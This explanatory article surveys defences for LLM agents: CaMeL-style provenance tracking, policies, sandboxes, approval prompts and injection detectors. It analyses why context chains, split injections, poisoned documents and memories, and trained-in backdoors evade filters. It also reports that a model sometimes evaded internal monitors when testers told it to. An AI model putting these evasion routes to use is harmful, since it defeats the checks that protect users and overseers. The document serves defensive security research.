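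### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which attaches tags to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules. If the system computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted, and

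readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

so only people who may read both sources may read the result.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. A typical policy for sending data *d* to a set of recipients *R* allows the call if the recipients come from a trusted source, such as the user's request. Otherwise it allows the call only if

R ⊆ readers(d)

which means that every recipient already has permission to read the data.

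Bob's address came from the notes, so it is untrusted. If Bob has access to the document, his real address passes the second test and the interpreter sends the email without asking the user. The attacker's address fails, and the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user. However, if the attacker substitutes the address of a colleague who may also read the document, the check passes and the email goes to the wrong person.

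### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) quotes CaMeL's published result with GPT-4o as 53.6 percent of tasks completed and no successful attacks. In the paper's own run, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed 83.0 percent of tasks, and 57.7 percent of attacks on it succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67 percent without naming the model.

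Other teams have since run CaMeL and found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) and *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tested CaMeL with and without its policy checks. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed in each test.

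| Test | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Garby: banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 37.5 |
| Garby: banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 | 37.5 |
| Zhou: Slack, four models from 2026 | 62–81 | 19–29 |

Most of the loss therefore comes from the policies, and much less comes from separating the planner from outside text. The separation also stops most of the attacks. Garby and colleagues classified 97 of the 144 banking pairs of task and attack as needing a tool call that a plan for the user's task would never contain. In the other 47, the attacker could succeed by changing a value in the plan.

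With the policy checks off, five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded. Two of the five were in the supposedly safe group. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program that could call whichever tool the file named. With the checks on, none of 588 completed runs succeeded.

On these figures, the policies prevented nearly half of the useful work while stopping fewer than one attack in a hundred. The figures understate the policies' value because AgentDojo's standard attacks are old and fixed. The four models in Zhou and colleagues' test resisted all 105 Slack attacks even without policies. To imitate a stronger attacker, the researchers forced the models that read outside text to obey any planted instruction. They used their own system, ELBA, which checks each program before running it but lets the agent plan again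 after reading. Up to 42 percent of the forced attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model. None of 2,940 succeeded with policies, but the agents completed 33 to 44 percent fewer tasks under attack.

### Why useful work fails

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the planner has to write the program without seeing the list. In other cases the plan is sound, but the policy forbids what the user wants, such as paying a bill to the account number printed on it.

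CaMeL is also slow and expensive. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that it uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as normal. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the delay to the long programs that the planner writes, the repeated attempts when a program fails, and the extra calls to the quarantined model.

Someone must also write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper acknowledges is a burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large firms with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. Small mistakes can also leave gaps in the protection. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a hand-written check on fields with names such as "recipient" and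 "to". AgentDojo's email tool uses the names "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", so the check missed all three fields.

The interpreter can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made CaMeL treat it as trusted. They also found that CaMeL can leak secrets when a program fails, because it starts the next attempt from outside the part of the system that tracks data. Whether the policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated failures can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

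Their own system, LLMbda, has tracking rules that they proved correct with the proof checker Lean. With its checks always on, their agent completed 75 percent of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's share. It does better partly because the planner may declare a particular piece of untrusted data trustworthy. On another model, Qwen3.7-plus, removing that ability lowered the share of tasks completed from 75 to 62.5 percent.

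### What developers have built on it

Tracking the origin of data reached a commercial product in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that the company's Agent Framework includes FIDES, which labels all content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. FIDES, first described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is related to CaMeL but has a looser design. Its planner works one step at a time and can read a hidden value, but the policy then restricts what it can do. CaMeL itself seems to remain a research system. According to *Inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in AI agent deployments*, an undated article from the security vendor Sophos, nobody has built a version fit for production.

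*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL by adding checks on the plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts the design to groups of agents, but this version requires developers to document in advance what each tool returns.

The hardest case so far is an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for every screen it could predict. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five tool calls on AgentDojo. With the defence, the agent kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models running without it.

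An attacker could no longer add actions to the plan but could still influence which planned branches ran. For example, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues left out policy checks because a click might close a window or delete a file, so it has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to.

### Poisoned documents, tool descriptions and memories

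CaMeL can block an action that depends on a poisoned document if someone has labelled the document correctly. Suppose an attacker changes Harlow Printing's account number in the accounting firm's supplier file. The interpreter can stop the payment or require approval if the firm has labelled the file as untrusted. But if the firm trusts the file because its own staff normally write it, the money goes to the attacker.

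Some users also ask the agent to follow a document's instructions. Only two of the 1,296 attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The attack could not have been blocked without also blocking the user's task. CaMeL also does not protect a user who only wants an answer. Tallam and Miller point out that it does not inspect the agent's final answer, so a false statement from a poisoned document can reach the user.

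Poisoned tool descriptions are a more basic problem, because the planner has to read the descriptions to write its program. Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL and FIDES both assume a trustworthy user, planner and set of tools, which puts this attack outside the scope of both designs.

CaMeL can cover memories only if the memory system stores the tags along with the text. Garby and colleagues stress that the protection applies only where data is tracked.

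### When the attacker is the user or the planner

In a STAC attack, every request comes from the user, so a policy based on the origin of data would not block any of them. A policy could still forbid a particular action regardless of who asks, such as deleting the last copy of a file, but someone would have to anticipate it. The summary links that companies use to plant recommendations cause a similar problem, because they put the company's words in the user's input box and the planner receives them as the user's request.

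A backdoored planner is worse. Dehghantanha counts the model's weights among the components whose compromise undermines the whole system. CaMeL should still block some triggers, because a trigger in a web page or a project file never reaches the planner. If the trigger is in the user's request, however, the planner reads it and can then write any program, leaving only the policy check to limit what the program does.

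How much the check helps depends on the kind of policy. A backdoored planner could write the attacker's address into its program, and a system that assumes the planner is uncompromised would treat that address as trusted. A rule that every recipient must already have permission to read the document would still stop the email. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this for LLMbda, in which even a fully compromised planner can do no more than the checks inside the tools allow. The guarantee fails if the planner may declare untrusted data trustworthy, an ability that made their agent more useful.

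### Fewer tools and a smaller space

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its job requires. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* offers the rule of thumb that anything an agent can do for a user can also happen because of a model's mistake or a prompt injection. An agent that only summarizes invoices therefore should not be able to pay them.

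It is hard to know in advance which tools a task will need. AgentDojo includes a filter that has a model choose the tools before the agent reads any outside data. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test of the filter with GPT-4o, the agent completed 73.1 percent of tasks, and 6.8 percent of attacks succeeded. *The Same Zero* reports that no attack succeeded when the same filter was used with a DeepSeek model on the banking tasks, but the agent completed the user's task in only 25.0 percent of runs, compared with 86.6 percent without a defence. Only 4.3 percent of attacks had succeeded against the undefended agent, so the filter prevented few attacks and stopped the agent from doing most of the work it would otherwise have completed.

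A sandbox confines the agent's programs to certain folders and network addresses, regardless of what the agent has read or what its weights contain. But it doesn't prevent the agent from misusing the actions it permits, so an agent that is allowed to send email can send a secret by email.

Rules that compare the text of a command with a list are easier to get around. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, which checked only the first of several joined commands against its list of forbidden ones. A short program can also open a forbidden file without using any command on the list.

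### Whether people read what they approve

When a policy check fails, CaMeL and most similar designs ask the user. This helps only if the user reads the question, and the available evidence is discouraging. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of questions in a session. In 31, the question showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports involved both. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar questions, and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

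The first source covers only reported cases, and the second relies on what people say about themselves, so neither measures what share of questions people read. Both still suggest that a system should ask less often and give more information when it does.

A sandbox can reduce the number of questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked 84 percent fewer questions when actions inside a sandbox were approved automatically, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Tracking the origin of data also helps. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals that an agent built on OpenAI's o3-mini needed for the AgentDojo tasks it completed. The agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals per run of the benchmark when it asked before every consequential action, 32.4 when it asked only after a policy check failed, and 18.8 with FIDES. The researchers assumed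 that the user would reject every malicious action, so they measured the user's workload but did not test the user's attention.

They also let the agent ask the user to approve a piece of data instead of each action based on it. An email with ten errands then needs one approval instead of ten. That approval is riskier, however, because a user who overlooks one planted errand authorizes it along with the other nine.

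A compromised agent could also show the user one action and then carry out another. Ma and Schmid's system, SecureClaw, ties each approval to the exact request, including the recipient and the version of the document. Only a separate program can access the email service, and it rejects the request if anything has changed since the approval.

### Actions that can be undone

*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that each question show whether the user could reverse the action, and give a stronger warning if the action is hard to undo. A system can also offer a reversible action in place of a final one. When SecureClaw refuses to send an email, for example, it can suggest saving a draft for someone to approve.

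This is one of the few limits that also work when the attacker is the user. If deleted files had gone to a store that neither the agent nor the user could empty, the patent application in the STAC example would have survived, even though the agent carried out all three requests. This approach can't retrieve a document that has already reached a stranger, so the system has to check outgoing data before the agent sends it.

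## Why these attacks are harder to detect than direct prompt injection

Restricting an agent's tools would matter less if a filter could reliably recognize attacks. Context chains and poisoned data seem especially hard to recognize because they don't have to contain an instruction to break the rules. Whether they are harder to detect than a direct injection depends on what the defender examines and when.

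### The attacks side by side

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Where the malicious content sits | Delay before it acts | What a defender must inspect | Can the defender remove the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A user's messages | One message | None | That message | Yes, by ending the session |
| Indirect prompt injection | A page, email or file the agent reads | One tool result | Usually none once the agent reads it | That tool result | Yes, by deleting the text |
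| Context chain (STAC) | A user's messages | In the combination of requests | A few turns | The whole session and its effects on files | Only by stopping the user |
| Task split across sessions (DecompBench) | One or more accounts | In several separate transcripts | Hours to weeks | Linked accounts, or the victim's own systems | Only by banning accounts, which the attacker can replace |
| False memory | Text the assistant reads | The memory store | Until a related request | Saved memories and their origin | Yes, if the defender finds every copy |
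| Poisoned document | A source that feeds the knowledge base | The knowledge base | Until a matching question | Documents and their editing history | Yes, along with index entries and cached text |
| Poisoned tool description | A connected tool server | The description | Until its condition occurs | Every version of the description | Yes, by disconnecting the server |
| Backdoor from pretraining | Many public web pages | The corpus, then the weights | Months or years | The corpus, the weights and the agent's actions | Only by retraining, with uncertain results unless it starts afresh |
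| Backdoor from agent training | Training records or a published model | The weights | Until the trigger appears | The records, the weights and the agent's actions | Yes, by changing to a clean model, if one exists |

Most of the covert attacks require more of the attacker, but their effects outlast the session. Dehghantanha lists only user input or accessible content as the precondition for a prompt injection, whereas poisoning a search index requires a way to change the collection. Backdoors also take effect later than most prompt injections. Of the 57 prompt-injection attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued, 52 take effect as soon as the agent processes the text, while all 19 backdoors wait for a trigger, as the definition of a backdoor requires.

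### The argument in premises

The case for the claim runs as follows:

1. In a direct injection, the attack text arrives in one message, which a filter can inspect before the agent acts.
2. In a context chain, no single message has to contain the harmful goal.
3. In a poisoning attack, the planted text takes effect later and somewhere else, and tests without the trigger look normal.
4. Most filters judge one item at a time.
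5. Therefore such filters miss chains and poison more often than they miss direct injections.

The conclusion that these attacks are harder to detect than direct prompt injection also depends on filters usually recognizing an attack when they can examine the whole text. If filters miss most direct injections too, their detection rate can't be much lower for other attacks.

### Attack text in plain view

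Defences that do well in their developers' tests can fail against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each one. They used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with more than 500 people. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own tests, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

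Four of the 12 were filters that classify text as safe or unsafe. The researchers' search program proposed a wording, received the filter's confidence score and tried again. It succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override the user. One presented the deletion of a file as a record-keeping step under company policy. A filter strict enough to catch that text would also flag many legitimate ones, so a well-adapted injection gains much of the protection from detection that a false document or a chain has from the start.

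The filter tests used text planted in an agent's data, but defences against harmful requests from the user did no better. Circuit breakers, a training method that held single-message attacks to a 3.8 percent success rate in its developers' tests, failed every time against an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Single-message attacks therefore seemed less effective than long conversations at least partly because the single-message attacks tested were weaker.

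Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, when they were attacking filters, a score after every attempt. Few outsiders would have that much feedback. The researchers still recommend filters as a lightweight way to stop unsophisticated attackers within a broader defence.

### Filters against attacks that nobody has adapted

Filters also miss many standard attacks. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 detectors on the kind of text they would screen inside an agent. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for two agent benchmarks, without running a model, to produce outputs known to be harmless. Liu then replayed the same calls with attacks planted in the data to identify exactly which outputs the attacks changed. The comparison also used BIPIA, an older benchmark with instructions planted in emails, tables and code.

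The table shows, for six of the detectors, the percentage of attacks each caught when Liu set it to flag 1 percent of harmless items. The last column gives false alarms on harmless AgentDojo outputs at each detector's normal setting.

| Detector | AgentDojo | tau-Bench | BIPIA | False alarms, normal setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
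| Prismor | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| PIGuard | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 | 29.5 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 | 30.1 |

The detector PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA but caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so its high score mostly reflects training on that kind of text. Training on an attack's wording was not enough for PIGuard to detect it reliably in a different context. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in tau-Bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1 percent of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8 percent of the outputs containing the other nine.

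False alarms were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks. PIGuard flagged nearly a third of harmless outputs and gave its highest danger score to a message confirming a password change. Flagging so much may help explain why it resisted Nasr and colleagues' attacks better than the other filters did, since it leaves an attacker fewer wordings that would get past it.

Liu's figures are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed and Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless data used in the test. The figures are for indirect injection, so they don't show whether direct injection is easier to catch, though it may be, since most detectors were trained on prompts. They do show that a filter built to find injected instructions can miss a complete one inside a single item.

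### Resistance without detection

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that when GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, was tested against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and 3.77 percent of indirect ones succeeded. Indirect attacks were therefore about 75 times as likely to succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.99 percent of direct attacks and 99.79 percent of indirect ones, which made indirect attacks roughly 20 times as likely to succeed. These rates do not directly measure detection, because a model may ignore an injection that no filter noticed.

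OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, which probably inflates both models' results. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan using 1,810 selected indirect attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has similarly strong results. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios and that the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test was 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. As recently as February, Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse when operating a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them, according to VentureBeat.

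Some models still follow planted instructions during long tasks. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions at many points in long jobs that involved running commands, changing code and installing software. The average attack success rate was 19.6 percent, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 percent. Guard models gave only limited protection.

This progress does not automatically carry over to attacks without a visible instruction. Claude Opus 5, which had no failures in the browser test, fully completed 42.7 percent of the divided crimes in DecompBench. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but training a model to resist planted instructions does not obviously make it more likely to refuse an ordinary database query.

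### When no message contains the goal

The premise about context chains is sound, at least for well-made ones. Suppose an attacker needs six requests, each indistinguishable from honest work. A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest requests will flag each of the attacker's requests at the same rate. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9 percent

which is also the chance for an honest user who makes six similar requests. A stricter threshold would catch more attackers and more honest users in equal proportion. No filter confined to single messages can do better, whatever model it runs on.

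Real chains are rarely that clean, which may be why an ordinary message filter roughly halved the success of tool chaining in AgentLAB.

An attacker can also split up an indirect injection. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split malicious instructions into two incomplete parts and hid them in long documents that an agent would read. Across seven models, the divided attack succeeded 61.4 percent of the time on average, while a comparable attack that stated the instruction in full succeeded 32.8 percent of the time. The divided attack also worked when the parts arrived in separate tool results, so a filter that checks each result separately would never receive the whole instruction.

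The experiment measured what agents did, so it does not give a detection rate. The divided attack also included about 8,000 tokens of padding, which the other attack lacked, and an instruction to combine the parts. A filter could look for such instructions. STAC's chains don't contain one, because the user just asks for the next step.

A person who reads only the agent's final reply may not learn that the agent did something harmful, though the effects may be visible elsewhere, such as a missing file or a payment to an unfamiliar account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which attackers had to make an agent do harm without any sign of it in the reply. They succeeded in 8,648 of 272,000 attempts, or about 3 percent. A monitor that recorded the agent's tool calls would still have captured the harmful ones.

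### When the planted text acts later

Poisoned systems pass ordinary tests. The agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining never ran the payload in response to any of 300 ordinary requests. Testing a system without the trigger, or without asking the question that a false document answers, reveals almost nothing about the attack.

But the delay also gives the defender time. A filter on a user's message has perhaps a second to run before the agent acts. A false supplier record may sit in a knowledge base for three weeks before anyone pays the supplier, which leaves time for a slow, resource-intensive check against the original contract. Afterwards, the firm can also examine the record, its author and its editing history if it kept them. Direct injections leave a transcript too, but the defender has no chance to find them before they are sent.

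Detection depends heavily on how the poisoned text is worded. Torres and colleagues ran two prompt-injection defences on the texts they had used to poison memories. PromptArmor, using a ChatGPT model, caught 85 percent of those written as commands but only 6 percent of those written as false facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to detect injections, caught none of either kind, so the lack of a command cannot be the only reason these tools fail.

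Defenders can delete stored poison, but this is not yet an established practice. Truong-Le and colleagues counted 452 safeguards in the literature. Only 14 repair a compromised system, for example by cleaning its memory, and two help an organization recover after an incident. Their sources linked safeguards to particular attacks in 660 cases, but the safeguard was tested in only 278 of these and gave strong protection in 32.

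Trained-in backdoors offer much less to audit, because nobody can read a trigger directly from a model's weights. Microsoft's scanner finds many backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable do not apply to ordinary poisoned language models. Neither result covers most of what an attacker would want from an agent, such as a single unauthorized tool call.

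### Monitors that read more than one item

Lightweight filters generally judge one item at a time. All 15 of Liu's detectors score a single piece of text, and some have to split long texts into segments. Adding the user's request did not reliably help. When Liu supplied it to Sheltron, a detector not documented for this use, the detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1 to 9.0 percent.

OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's complete sessions internally, including the model's written reasoning, and runs a similar system when outside customers use the model with tools. The system looks for misaligned behaviour by the model, not for attackers, but it might still flag an agent that suddenly sends files to a stranger, whatever the cause. Brown and colleagues' monitor also compares sessions from different accounts.

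These monitors weaken the argument but don't refute it, because a session monitor must still connect the steps of a chain, and a monitor that reads reasoning depends on what the model writes there. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and that Astra sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to.

### The missing comparison

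No published study seems to have tested one detector on direct injections, context chains, false documents and trained-in backdoors at the same false-alarm rate. The claim that filters miss covert attacks more often therefore rests on comparing results obtained with different agents, attacks and judges.

The experiments that come closest to testing this vary one feature at a time. Torres and colleagues compare PromptArmor's results on commands and on false statements. Brown and colleagues' ordinary monitor caught far fewer divided tasks when the attack was distributed than when it stayed within one conversation. Both results support the claim that these attacks are harder to detect than direct prompt injection. However, AgentLAB's filter reduced the success of tool chains far more than that of open persuasion, which suggests the opposite.

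A fair test would use one agent and one harmful outcome, such as a payment to the wrong account, and deliver the attack by each route. Attackers would need the same budget and the same knowledge of the defence in every case. Researchers would also need to record when the detector raised the alarm, because an alert after the payment is much less useful than one before it.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

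Even a good detector struggles when attacks are rare. Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, of which ten are malicious. A detector catches 90 percent of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. Each day it produces

10 × 0.90 = 9 true alarms

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

so only about one alarm in 1,100 is genuine. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the alarms take about 830 hours, or more than a hundred people working eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest session in 111,000.

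Existing tests are far too small to establish a rate that low. Wolf Defender raised no false alarms on Liu's 1,533 harmless tau-Bench outputs, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent would produce the same result about 5 percent of the time. At a million sessions a day, that detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms daily.

Checking every item makes a false alarm more likely in each session. If a session contains 20 tool results and each has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about 18 percent of sessions without an attack will have at least one. Liu's tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1 percent of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which interrupted 69.1 percent of the tasks.

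A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same accuracy and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, about eight true alarms and 100 false ones remain, which a few reviewers can handle. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because different detectors often misclassify the same text.

This arithmetic also applies to direct injection, but alarms about covert attacks take more work to resolve. A reviewer can usually judge a direct injection from one message. To judge a suspected chain, the reviewer has to read a session or compare several accounts, and to judge a suspected false document, someone has to find out what is true. With a suspected backdoor, the reviewer may have nothing to examine except an odd tool call that could equally be a mistake.

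### The claim that survives

Context chains are harder to detect than direct prompt injection when a filter reads one message at a time. If every step resembles honest work, the filter cannot tell the attacker from an ordinary user, whereas a direct injection usually contains some text the filter can recognize. A monitor that reads the whole session, or a check on what happened to the files, removes much of the attacker's advantage. The attacker can regain it by splitting the task across unconnected accounts, unless the defender can examine the systems where the effects accumulate.

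Poisoned stored text is harder to detect than direct prompt injection mainly when it is a plausible false statement. Filters that look for commands tend to miss such statements, and no filter can recognize a wrong account number without access to the right one. A stored command is not clearly harder to recognize than the same command in an email. The owner of a memory store or knowledge base can also inspect it before the attack takes effect, trace an entry to its source and delete it, if the system kept the necessary records.

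Backdoors trained into a model are hardest to detect before the trigger appears. There may be no attack text in the user's message or elsewhere in the context, the model behaves normally in ordinary tests, and existing methods of searching for backdoors cover only some kinds of trigger and payload. Once the backdoor activates, the resulting tool call can be inspected like any other, but blocking it does not identify the cause.
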